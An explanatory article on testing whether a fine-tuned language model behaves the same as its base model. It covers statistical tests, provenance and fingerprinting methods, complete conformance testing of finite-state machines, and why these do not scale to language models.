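# Behavioural equivalence testing of fine-tuned language models against their base models

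## What it means for two language models to behave the same

Behavioural equivalence testing compares two systems by their outputs alone. For language models, the two systems are usually one model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data that adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). The person who wants the comparison often did not do the training. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) lists fine-tuning among the changes that a provider may make, without telling its customers, to a model it serves. Those customers can do little more than send the model questions and read its answers.

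Whether fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour depends on what counts as the same behaviour. Two pocket calculators behave the same if they give the same result for every sum. A language model instead assigns a probability to each of many possible answers to a question, so "the same" can be defined in several ways, some far stricter than others.

### How a model produces an answer, and how much of this a tester sees

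A language model reads a prompt, the text that the user sends, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then computes the probability of each token in that vocabulary coming next. The software that runs the model picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called the temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities as the model computed them, lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Some models do not accept a temperature setting, including the three OpenAI models that Xu and Wu (2026) compared in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*.

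A model's output distribution for a prompt consists of the probabilities of all possible answers to it. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, sampled from these distributions by giving 165 models one-word tasks in four languages, such as naming a random number or flipping a coin. He repeated each request 30 times in most cases. In the median case, the most common answer made up 71% of the replies.

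The base model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning under test. In most experiments, it has already had further training after its initial training on internet text. Gao and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. A model without any such further training is called a pretrained model. These experiments therefore measure the effect of adjusting a working assistant, not of turning a pretrained model into one.

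How much a tester can learn depends on their level of access. A tester who has the weights can compute the probability of any answer to any prompt. But comparing the two models' weights number by number does not settle whether behaviour changed, because one can shuffle the internal units of a network's layers, and so rearrange its weights, without changing its output (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, *Independence Tests for Language Models*).

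Log-probability access is a step down. The tester sees the output text and also the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to some of the tokens. A token with a probability of 60% has a (natural) log-probability of about −0.51, and exponentiating that number recovers the 60%. As *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes, this lets evaluators estimate a distribution directly instead of by repeated sampling. It is a minority privilege, though. In a count for *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on the marketplace OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, or 23%, and they did so only for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. (An endpoint is one address at which one provider serves one model.)

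With black-box access, the tester can only send prompts and read the text the model returns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. To estimate the probability of a response, the tester has to send the same prompt many times and count how often that response appears.

### Four meanings of "the same"

Suppose a prompt asks for a coin flip. The base model answers "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, while the fine-tuned model answers "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40%. On every other prompt, their output distributions are identical. Do the two models behave the same?

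In the strictest sense, called exact equivalence, a base model and its fine-tuned version behave the same if the base model's probability P(*y* | *x*) equals the fine-tuned model's probability Q(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* and every answer *y*. A difference on a single prompt is enough to break exact equivalence. Nobody can verify it by prompting the models, because there are far too many possible prompts to try.

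A tester can settle for equality on a chosen set of prompts, such as those a business sends every day. Gao and colleagues examine this hypothesis under the name "model equality testing". The coin-flipping pair passes if the set contains only Wikipedia passages to continue, but fails if the tester adds the coin prompt, although neither model has changed.

Often the exact words matter less than some property of them, such as toxicity. The tester then scores each answer with a program and checks whether the two models produce the same distribution of scores. The coin-flipping pair passes a toxicity test, even with the coin prompt included, because "heads" and "tails" are equally harmless. The pair would fail if the program scored "heads" as 1 and "tails" as 0.

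Finally, a tester may accept some difference and ask only that it stay below a limit fixed in advance. This is equivalence within a tolerance, and it requires a measure of distance. A common one is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all answers:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(*y*) − Q(*y*)|

For the coin prompt, the total variation distance is ½ (|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.1. This means that no answer or group of answers differs in probability by more than 10 percentage points between the two models. A person who sees a single coin flip from one of the two models, chosen at random, can guess which model produced it with at most 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for blind guessing. The pair passes the test if the limit on the distance is 0.15 but fails if it is 0.05.

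Exact equivalence implies equality on any chosen set of prompts, which implies equality of any score on those prompts. A tolerance has no fixed place in this order from strict to loose, because it loosens whichever of these the tester applies it to. For example, the coin-flipping pair has identical toxicity scores but would fail a limit of 0.05 on the distance between their answers. A limit is also incomplete until the tester specifies how to combine distances across prompts. If a fine-tuned model answers one prompt in a hundred entirely differently and the rest exactly as before, the average distance is 0.01 and the largest is 1.

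### Why equal accuracy and equal favourite answers are weak evidence

People often compare models by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, but models with the same accuracy can behave differently. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and the base model always answers the first correctly and the second incorrectly. If the fine-tuned model always does the reverse, both models have an accuracy of 50%.

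It is common for two models to have similar accuracy but get different questions right, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. They called answers that switch between right and wrong "flips". Accuracy typically moved by 2 points or less while 5% or more of the answers changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

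Those figures come from compressed models, and many rest on a single answer per question. Xu and Wu largely avoided the second problem by asking each of three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times per question. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the shift was statistically significant. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score on a test of instruction following fell by only 2 points, but 10.7% of the questions became reliably easier for the model and 13.3% reliably harder. In a similar study of smaller models, *Beyond the Mean* (2026), asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had reliably changed. None of this work isolates fine-tuning, since a vendor's new version may differ from the old one in many ways, but gains and losses can cancel out in an average whatever caused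 them.

Comparing two models' most likely answers can miss differences between their distributions. At temperature 0, a model that gives "heads" with 60% probability and one that gives it with 99% probability both return "heads" every time. Gao and colleagues note that greedy decoding checks only whether the most likely tokens match, while many users sample and so also see less likely tokens. Different answers at temperature 0 do show that the distributions differ, at least if the serving software adds no randomness.

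### What a statistical test can and cannot report

A black-box tester sees samples and has to infer the distributions behind them. Suppose the tester asks each model for 100 coin flips and gets 50 heads from the base model and 60 from the fine-tuned one. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. It starts from a null hypothesis of no difference, which here means that both models give "heads" with the same probability. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as wide as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.16, so two identical models would produce such a gap about one time in six. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the models are identical. With 1,000 flips from each model and the same proportions, the p-value drops to about 0.000007.

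The tester picks a threshold before looking at the data, conventionally 0.05, and reports a difference when the p-value falls below it. That threshold sets the false alarm rate, or Type I error rate. At 0.05, the test will report a difference between two identical models about one time in twenty. This rate applies only to a single test, and a tester who runs a separate test on each of twenty prompts, with no correction, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

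Power is the probability that the test detects a difference when one exists. With 100 flips per model, the power to tell 50/50 from 60/40 is only about 29%. Reaching 80% power takes about 390 flips per model, and 1,000 flips bring it to 99%. Smaller differences need far more flips, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference. Telling 50/50 from 51/49 with 80% power takes about 39,000 flips per model.

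A test that finds no difference therefore does not show that none exists. A tester who stops at 100 flips will miss the change in the coin-flipping pair seven times out of ten, and may then conclude that the models behave the same. Singh makes this objection to much of the published evidence on compressed models, and notes that a small enough evaluation cannot detect anything. However many samples the tester takes, some differences will be too small to detect, and the samples carry no information about prompts outside the set. To get evidence that the models behave the same, the tester must start by assuming that the difference exceeds a stated tolerance, and then try to reject that assumption.

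### Two neighbouring questions: descent and identity

Provenance testing also compares models by their answers, and its results are easy to mistake for results about equivalence. Researchers use it to determine whether one model descends from another, for example when a start-up has fine-tuned somebody else's model but claims to have built its own. A provenance test uses similar behaviour as evidence of descent, whereas an equivalence test is meant to establish whether the behaviour is similar.

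Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model descends from another using only black-box access. The tester sends short random prompts whose continuation is hard to guess to the suspect model and its supposed parent, and records the most likely next token from each. Their similarity is the share of prompts on which these tokens match. Some matches are coincidental, so the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with each of a group of control models that are not its ancestors. The tester declares descent only if a standard test for comparing proportions shows that the suspect agrees with the parent more often than with every control. The Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

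On two collections of public models with up to 4 billion parameters, and with 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parent–child pairs the test declared were real, and it found 80–90% of the real pairs. With more prompts, the test found more real pairs but also declared more false ones. Nikolić and colleagues convincingly explain that, with enough prompts, the test detects genuine similarities that have causes other than descent, such as similar training data. The 5% false alarm rate covers only errors due to the random choice of prompts, not errors due to these similarities. The choice of controls also matters. With only four controls drawn at random, fewer than 10% of the declared pairs were real in the more varied collection. When the test declares no descent, it may have lacked the power to detect it.

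Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, later re-ran the test on pairs in which one model often received plain text and the other received the same text in a chat format. The test had a 56% probability of ranking a related pair above an unrelated one, little better than chance, compared with 99% when every model received plain text. The *Stemma* method, which compares answers to multiple-choice questions, reached 97% in the mixed setting. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, object that earlier methods do not control their errors. Their method returns a set of candidate ancestors instead of a single verdict. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of trials and had 2.1 members on average.

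A fine-tuned model does not always behave more like its parent than an unrelated model does. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues use the weights of two models to test for descent, with the null hypothesis that the models started from independent random weights. Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs. They also measured how far the models' output distributions diverged. By that measure, CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, was further from its parent than two independently trained models were. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, likewise found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. They therefore look for traces of the order in which the parent saw its training data, which requires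 access to that order. So a positive provenance result does not show that fine-tuning left behaviour unchanged. A fine-tuned model may disagree with its parent on half of all prompts and still count as its child, as long as the control models disagree more.

Fingerprinting identifies which of a list of known models is answering. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, does this with requests such as "Name a sound", and 40 one-word answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. The method finds the nearest match, which need not be exact. Parikh also compared 96 endpoints with other providers' endpoints for the same model. Of these, 22 gave detectably different answers, but the method still identified 18 of the 22 as the model their providers advertised. A lightly fine-tuned model could be identified as its base model in the same way.

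## Complete tests for deterministic finite-state machines

None of the tests described so far can show that two systems behave the same for every possible input, but such tests exist for finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has finitely many internal states, and its output and next state depend only on its current state and input. Engineers use these machines to model circuits, communication protocols and telephone switches. Under certain assumptions, a tester can prove that a machine does exactly what its design prescribes by giving it a limited number of inputs and observing only its outputs. Language models violate several of these assumptions, because their answers are random and they have an enormous number of states, but the theory still shows what a proof of equivalence requires.

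### The conformance problem

The standard model is the Mealy machine, which produces an output each time it receives an input. It consists of finite sets of states, inputs and outputs, and two functions. The function λ(*s*, *x*) gives the output for input *x* in state *s*, and δ(*s*, *x*) gives the next state. In a deterministic machine, the current state and input completely determine both the output and the next state.

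In *Conformance Testing*, Gargantini (2005) explains the methods with a machine that has three states, two inputs (*a* and *b*) and two outputs (0 and 1). It starts in state s1. The table shows this machine, which serves as the specification, and two faulty implementations, F1 and F2. Each entry gives the output, then the next state.

| State | Input | Specification | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
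| s1 | a | 0, s1 | 0, s1 | 0, s2 |
| s1 | b | 1, s2 | 1, s2 | 0, s1 |
| s2 | a | 1, s2 | 1, s2 | 1, s3 |
| s2 | b | 1, s3 | 1, s3 | 1, s2 |
| s3 | a | 0, s3 | 0, s3 | 0, s1 |
| s3 | b | 0, s1 | 1, s1 | 1, s3 |

F1 has a single output fault, outputting 1 instead of 0 for *b* in s3. All six of F2's transitions have transfer faults, meaning that they lead to the wrong state, and two of them also have the wrong output.

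In a conformance test, the tester knows the specification but can only send inputs to the implementation and observe its outputs. The implementation conforms if it produces the same outputs as the specification for every input sequence. This is exact equivalence for systems without randomness. In a comparison of language models, the base model would be the specification and the fine-tuned model would be the implementation.

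The problem goes back to a 1956 paper by Edward Moore on thought experiments with machines, according to Lee and Yannakakis's survey, *Conformance Testing*. Moore proposed a solution and asked for a better one. Hennie (1964), in *Fault Detecting Experiments for Sequential Circuits*, designed tests for switching circuits. They are easiest to apply when the circuit has no more states than its design and the design has a distinguishing sequence, an input sequence that produces a different output from each state. Without such a sequence, Hennie's tests can become exponentially long. In 1973, Vasilevskii proved that much shorter tests exist for machines with a reset, but gave no efficient way to construct them. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gave an efficient construction, now known as the W-method.

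### What the tester has to assume

No finite set of tests can rule out every possible fault. As Vaandrager and Melse (2025) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, if the longest test has *N* inputs, a faulty implementation may pass every test by behaving correctly for the first *N* inputs and incorrectly only after that.

The tester therefore has to restrict the implementations under consideration to a class called the fault domain. A test suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that conforms to the specification passes and every other machine in the domain fails. A failure proves a fault in any implementation, but a pass proves conformance only if the implementation belongs to the fault domain.

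The classical theory assumes that the specification defines an output and a next state for every input in every state, that the machine can reach all of its states, and that it is minimal, which means that no two of its states are equivalent. Equivalent states produce the same outputs for every input sequence, so no test could tell them apart, and a standard algorithm merges them beforehand. In a minimal machine, every pair of states has a separating sequence, an input sequence for which the two states give different outputs.

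The implementation must accept the same inputs as the specification and must not change during the test. Most methods also need a reliable reset, an input that returns the implementation to its initial state from any other state. The tester must also know an upper bound on the number of states in the implementation. In the simplest case, this bound is the number of states in the specification, so faults can alter outputs and transitions but cannot add states.

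### Why a tour of every transition is not enough

An obvious test exercises every transition of the specification at least once and checks the outputs. The input sequence *ababab* does this, and the specification outputs 011100. F1 outputs 011101 and fails on the last input. F2 outputs 011100 and passes, even though all its transitions are wrong. The tester expects the machine to move through s1, s1, s2, s2, s3, s3 and back to s1. F2 actually moves through s1, s2, s2, s3, s3, s1 and s1, and the outputs along that path happen to match the expected ones.

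A different tour, *bababa*, detects F2 on its first input, but a tester who does not know the fault has no reason to prefer either tour.

Chow showed that a tour detects every machine whose only faults are output faults, but can miss transfer faults. He also applied the W-method by hand to three real designs, deriving tests from each design and checking the responses against its specification. For a process control system with five states and four inputs, 48 test sequences revealed a subtle error that a tour of every transition, or even a test of every pair of consecutive transitions, could have missed. For a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs, about 400 sequences revealed eight errors, all of which a tour would also have found. Chow did not finish checking the third design, which came from telephone switching.

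A tour would be enough if the machine could report its current state on request. In the example, the tester would send a status request after each of the six transitions, making 12 inputs in total. Software seldom offers a status request in black-box testing, so the tester has to infer the state from further outputs.

### The W-method

The W-method replaces the status request with separating sequences. It combines two sets of input sequences, a transition cover P and a characterizing set W.

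The transition cover leads the machine to and through every transition. To construct it, the tester draws a tree that starts at s1, adds a branch for each input, and stops wherever a branch reaches a state that is already in the tree. The paths from the root make up the cover, including the empty path ε:

P = {ε, *a*, *b*, *ba*, *bb*, *bba*, *bbb*}

For example, *bb* leads to s3, and *bba* then takes the transition from s3 on input *a*.

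The characterizing set W contains a separating sequence for every pair of states. Here W = {*a*, *b*}. State s1 outputs 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*, s2 outputs 1 for both, and s3 outputs 0 for both. So *a* separates s2 from the other two states, and *b* separates s1 from s3.

The tester sends every sequence in P followed by every sequence in W, with a reset before each test. That makes 7 × 2 = 14 tests and, with the resets, 52 inputs. Some of these tests are redundant. As Vaandrager and Melse note, a machine that passes a test also passes every shorter test with which it begins. Eight tests with 34 inputs therefore suffice:

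| Test after reset | Expected output | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 00 | 00 | 01 |
| ab | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| baa | 111 | 111 | 001 |
| bab | 111 | 111 | 001 |
| bbaa | 1100 | 1100 | 0001 |
| bbab | 1100 | 1101 | 0001 |
| bbba | 1100 | 1110 | 0000 |
| bbbb | 1101 | 1111 | 0000 |

F1 fails the three tests that send *b* in state s3. F2 fails every test except *ab*. Its failure on *aa* reveals a transfer fault. After the first *a*, the machine should still be in s1 and output 0 for the second *a*, but F2 has moved to s2 and outputs 1.

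A tester must try both *a* and *b* after a transition. Suppose an implementation's only fault is that *a* takes it from s3 to s1 instead of leaving it in s3. The test *bbaa* gives the expected output, since s1 and s3 both output 0 for *a*. The test *bbab* gives 1101 instead of 1100, which reveals the fault.

The proof that the W-method misses no faults relies on counting states. After a reset, the sequences ε, *b* and *bb* should lead to s1, s2 and s3. If the implementation responds to *a* and *b* as expected at these three points, it must have been in three different states, because the three pairs of responses are different. It has at most three states, so the tester has now found all of them and can match each with a state in the specification. This would not follow if the implementation could have a fourth state. The remaining tests check that every transition has the right output and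 leads to the right state. An implementation that passes is identical to the specification, except perhaps for the names of its states.

### Shorter ways to identify a state

The Wp-method ("partial W") avoids some of these inputs. In *Test selection based on finite state models* (1991), Fujiwara, Bochmann and colleagues divided the test into two phases. The tester uses all of W only in the first phase, to confirm that the implementation has a counterpart to every state in the specification. In the second phase, which checks the remaining transitions, the tester uses only the sequences that separate the expected state from all others. For s2, this is just *a*, because no other state outputs 1 for *a*. For s3 it is *b*, and for s1 the tester still needs both.

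In the example, the Wp-method drops two of the 14 tests, *bab* and *bbaa*. Gargantini gives the new total as 44 inputs, although the sequences he lists add up to 43. F1 and F2 both fail in the first phase.

A distinguishing sequence can make even the reset unnecessary. In the example, *ab* is a distinguishing sequence because it produces 01 from s1, 11 from s2 and 00 from s3. It also moves the machine from s1 to s2, s2 to s3 and s3 to s1, so the tester can send *abababab* and observe the response from each state in turn. F1 fails on the sixth input. F2 passes this part because each of its states gives the right response to *ab*. The tester then uses 19 more inputs to check the individual transitions, taking each one and sending *ab* to identify the state it leads to. F2 fails on the second of these inputs.

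This test, which uses no resets, has 27 inputs, compared with 52 for the W-method and 43 for the Wp-method. Without the redundant tests that just repeat the beginning of another test, the W-method needs 34 inputs and the Wp-method needs 25, two fewer than the test without resets.

The sequence *ab* is a preset distinguishing sequence, meaning the tester fixes it in advance. With an adaptive distinguishing sequence, the tester chooses each input after seeing the previous output. In the example, the tester sends *a* first. If the output is 1, the machine was in s2, and the tester can stop. If the output is 0, the tester sends *b*. An output of 1 then means the machine was in s1, and 0 means it was in s3.

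Some minimal machines have neither a preset nor an adaptive distinguishing sequence. According to Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, the shortest preset sequence for a machine with *n* states may be exponentially long, whereas a machine that has an adaptive sequence has one of at most about *n*² inputs. The paper also states that deciding whether a preset sequence exists is PSPACE-complete, that is, as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, while an efficient algorithm can find an adaptive sequence if there is one.

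A weaker tool is the unique input/output (UIO) sequence, which distinguishes one state from all the others. An output of 1 for *a* identifies s2, 0 for *b* identifies s3, and 01 for *ab* identifies s1. In the UIO method, the tester takes each transition and then sends only the UIO sequence of the state where that transition should end. Gargantini notes that UIO sequences are more common in practice than distinguishing sequences.

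However, the UIO method can miss faults, because a response that is unique in the specification may not be unique in a faulty implementation. Suppose a fault causes s3 to output 1 for *a*, just as s2 does. A transition that leads to s3 instead of s2 then passes its check. In a machine as small as the example, the tests of other transitions would still expose the change to s3, but this is not guaranteed in general. A corrected version called UIOv also applies each UIO sequence to the other states, to confirm that none of them gives the same response.

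If a machine has neither a reset nor a distinguishing sequence, the tester can use a method of Hennie's, which Lee and Yannakakis illustrate with the same three-state machine. The tester wants to confirm that some state outputs 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*, as s1 should, but sending *a* may move a faulty machine to another state before the tester can send *b*. So the tester sends *a* three times and checks that the output is 000. Counting its starting point, the machine has now been in four states, but it has at most three. Its current state must be one it has already been in, and all of its earlier states output 0 for *a*. The tester therefore knows what another *a* would produce without sending it, and can send *b* instead. When there are more separating sequences, the tester has to nest these repetitions, which makes the test exponentially long. Lee and Yannakakis describe an algorithm that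 avoids this by choosing separating sequences at random and, with high probability, constructs a complete test of polynomial length.

### What complete tests cost

For a specification with *n* states and *p* inputs, the transition cover has up to about *pn* sequences and the characterizing set has up to *n* − 1. Combining them gives on the order of *pn*² tests of up to about 2*n* inputs each, for a total length of order *pn*³. Vasilevskii showed that some machines with a reset require a total length of this order, so no method can do better in the worst case.

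Vaandrager and Melse mention a model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs, for which *pn*³ is about 2.2 million. Yannakakis states that for almost all specifications, a test much shorter than the worst case is enough, with a length of about *pn* times a power of log *n*. Even so, Lee and Yannakakis consider complete tests impractically long for medium-sized machines, and report that testers often settle for executing every transition at least once.

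A complete test suite grows much faster if the implementation may have more states than the specification. Suppose a faulty version of the three-state machine has a fourth state, s4, which it enters instead of s1 after *b* in s3. In s4 it outputs 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*, as in s1, but *b* then leads to s3 instead of s2. This machine passes all 14 tests of the W-method because each ends at most one input after the machine enters s4. Gargantini gives a similar example, in which the longer test *bbbbb* reveals the fault.

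To catch such faults, Chow's method inserts extra inputs between the transition cover and the characterizing set. If the implementation may have up to *k* extra states, the tester tries every sequence of up to *k* inputs at that point. For the three-state machine, allowing one extra state increases the suite from 14 tests with 52 inputs to 30 tests with 136 inputs. Two extra states require 62 tests with 336 inputs, and ten require 16,382 tests.

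In general, *k* extra states multiply the length of the test by about *p*^*k*. No method can avoid this, because the extra states may form what Moore called a combination lock. In such a lock, only one input sequence leads to the faulty transition, and any wrong input along the way leads back out of the lock. A tester who knows nothing about the combination therefore has to try every possible sequence.

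Vaandrager and Melse argue that a small limit on extra states is unrealistic for a black box. A programmer who adds one variable with two possible values may double the number of states. For the TCP server, doubling would add 55 states and a factor of 13^55, which has 62 digits.

When testers suspect extra states but a complete test is impractical, Gargantini recommends using long input sequences without resets. Empirical studies support this approach, since frequent resets may keep the implementation from reaching the states that contain the faults. Long sequences make finding a fault more likely but do not guarantee it.

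### Changing the class of faults

Vaandrager and Melse limit how deep the extra states lie instead of how many there are. They start from a set A of input sequences that reach every state in the specification, such as A = {ε, *b*, *bb*} in the example. The new fault domain contains every implementation in which each state lies at most *k* inputs beyond a state that one of these sequences reaches. It also contains the implementations in which two of the sequences lead to equivalent states, which the tests expose anyway. They call a test suite that is complete for this domain *k*-A-complete.

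They proved that the W-method and the Wp-method already satisfy this stronger condition, so the same tests rule out many more faults than earlier proofs had shown. The 30 tests for one extra state in the example are complete for all implementations with up to four states. They are also complete for implementations with up to seven states if each state is at most one input away from a state that ε, *b* or *bb* reaches. For the TCP server with *k* = 2, the older guarantee covers implementations with up to 57 states, while the new domain includes some with 9,309.

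Several newer methods produce shorter test suites but do not satisfy the condition. One of them, the SPYH-method, produces five tests for a two-state turnstile that unlocks when someone inserts a coin. These tests are complete for implementations with up to three states. But a faulty turnstile with five states passes all of them, even though each extra state is only one input away from the states that A reaches. The W-method with *k* = 1 would detect this fault.

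The size of the tests still grows exponentially with *k*, and they can still miss a combination lock that is deeper than *k* inputs. Vaandrager and Melse leave open the empirical question of whether real faults tend to be shallow. They point to experiments by Hübner and colleagues, who inserted faults into implementations of an airbag controller and a speed monitor. Test suites from the W-method and the Wp-method found more of these faults than random testing did, even when the faulty system lay outside the fault domain for which the suites were complete.

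All these methods require a finite set of inputs because the tester has to try every input in every state. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2026) removes this restriction for machines whose inputs are, for instance, arbitrary integers. Each transition in such a symbolic machine has a guard (a condition on the input, such as "*x* is even") and an output function, such as *y* = 2*x*. The fault domain contains every machine whose guards and output functions come from two known finite lists and which has at most a stated number of distinguishable states.

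The tester then chooses a finite set of representative inputs. If two guards can both hold, the set must contain an input that satisfies both. If two output functions differ on any input that satisfies both guards, the set must also contain one such input on which they differ. Huang and Peleska proved that two machines which agree on all sequences of representative inputs agree on all input sequences. They replace each input in an arbitrary sequence with a representative that satisfies the same guards in both machines. Each machine then follows the same transitions as it did on the original sequence, and any difference between the machines' outputs would also appear for the representatives. The tester can therefore apply the W-method, or any other complete method, to the representative inputs alone.

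Their example has four states, five output functions and six guards: *x* ≤ 0, *x* > 0, *x* even, *x* odd, *x* strictly between −10 and 10, and *x* outside that range. Four integers, −11, −2, 7 and 14, are enough to represent all six guards. One faulty implementation checks in one state whether the input is positive instead of whether it is odd. The inputs 7 and 14 reveal this fault. Both machines output 14 for the first input, but for the second, the correct machine outputs 14 and the faulty one outputs 15.

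The guarantee of completeness holds only if the two lists are complete, and the tester cannot obtain them from the outputs. For a related method that learns a model of an unknown program, Huang and Peleska assume that source-code analysis supplies the conditions and output functions. In the example, a machine that behaves differently only when the input is 1,000,003 lies outside the fault domain because none of the six guards singles out that number, and it would pass every test made up of the four representative integers.

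## Random answers and very large numbers of states

Complete tests require outputs that repeat exactly and few enough states for the tester to visit them all. Researchers have worked out what happens to the theory for systems that meet neither requirement, such as language models. They have also tried to avoid both problems by replacing the language model with a small automaton.

### Why a single mismatch proves nothing

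If a deterministic machine should output 0 and outputs 1 instead, a single run proves a fault. But random machines can give different outputs even when they are identical. Two fair coins, for example, give different results in half of all paired flips. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time also differ in exactly half, so counting mismatches cannot distinguish the two cases. The tester has to compare how often each coin lands heads.

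A single output can still prove a difference if its probability under the specification is zero. Such outputs are rare in language models because the final softmax function gives every token a positive probability, as Chen, Gilroy and colleagues point out in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017). Operators often restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, which sets all other probabilities to zero, as Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues note in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024). But a black-box tester cannot tell a probability of zero from a small one, since a token that never appears in 1,000 samples may still have a probability of about 0.3%.

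The earlier figure of about 390 flips per model, for telling 50% from 60% with a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, comes from a general formula for the number of runs of each machine:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the two machines' probabilities of heads. The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. For 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 384, and a slightly more exact calculation gives 388. If a written specification sets the probability at 50%, the tester only has to sample the implementation and needs about 194 runs. Language models have no such specification, so a black-box tester has to sample the base model too.

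Every test in a suite needs these repetitions. The three-state machine in the previous section needed eight tests with a total of 34 inputs. Suppose its outputs were random, and a fault raised the probability of one test's result from 50% to 60%. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the tester has to use a stricter threshold for each test, and then needs about 630 runs of each to detect the fault. This raises the total from 34 inputs to about 21,000 per machine, and the tester would still miss most shifts of a few percentage points.

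### What it takes to tell random machines apart

A machine's transitions can be random too. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L∗-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a faulty coffee machine. When someone inserts a coin and presses the button, it makes coffee with 80% probability and otherwise resets. The two outcomes produce different outputs, so the tester always knows which state the machine is in. If they produced the same output, the tester could only assign a probability to each state.

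Suppose a tester has complete descriptions of several random machines and has to work out which of them is inside a black box. Deciding whether a preset test can do this is PSPACE-complete, as it is for deterministic machines. Deciding whether an adaptive test can do it is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm for the problem takes exponential time in the worst case. The adaptive problem is easy for deterministic machines, but randomness makes it hard because the tester has to plan for every possible output without knowing the machine's state.

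Checking whether two probabilistic automata are equivalent is much easier, provided that the tester has complete descriptions of both. Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, in *Language Equivalence for Probabilistic Automata*, call two automata equivalent if they accept every word (a sequence of input symbols) with the same probability. The tester computes this probability by multiplying the list of initial state probabilities by the matrix of transition probabilities for each symbol in turn, then adding up the probabilities of the accepting states.

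There are infinitely many words, but if two automata with *n* states in total differ on any word, they also differ on one with at most *n* symbols. This is because a list of *n* numbers describes which states the two automata may be in after each word, and at most *n* such lists can be linearly independent. Every further list is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so if the automata agree on the words that produced those, they also agree on the new word. An algorithm can therefore stop after a limited number of words, and takes on the order of *pn*³ steps for an alphabet of *p* symbols. Kiefer and colleagues also developed a faster randomised algorithm, with a small, adjustable probability of missing a difference. It compared two automata with 612 and 613 states in 4 seconds, while the deterministic algorithm took 93.

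Both algorithms take the probabilities from the descriptions. A black-box tester would have to estimate them from samples, and the difference in probability on the decisive word may be too small to detect.

In *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes*, Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager (2007) call two random processes equivalent if no finite test can distinguish them, where a statistical hypothesis test decides each verdict. They proved that, for a broad class of probabilistic automata, this definition agrees with an older one, under which equivalent processes have the same distributions over sequences of visible actions. So if two processes in this class differ in these distributions, some finite test can distinguish them. But the definition covers all finite tests, and a tester can carry out only a few of them.

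### Counting the states of a language model

A language model computes next-token probabilities from the text so far, so that text can serve as its state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses this to describe a language model as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a text that fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account. Each step adds a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one. The paper's toy model has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a three-token window, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The description works for any architecture, provided the window has a fixed length and drops old tokens in this way.

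A vocabulary of *T* tokens and a window of *K* tokens give *T* + *T*² + … + *T*^*K* states. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a window of only 50 tokens, or roughly 40 English words, would give about 2.5 × 10^255 states. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Real windows are much longer. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 has about 10^9,632 possible transitions between states. Its training data contained about 5 × 10^11 tokens.

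For a machine with *p* = 128,256 possible inputs and *n* = 2.5 × 10^255 states, the worst-case length of a complete test suite is on the order of *pn*³, or about 2 × 10^771 inputs. Even the much shorter tests that suffice for almost all machines would take more than 10^260 inputs.

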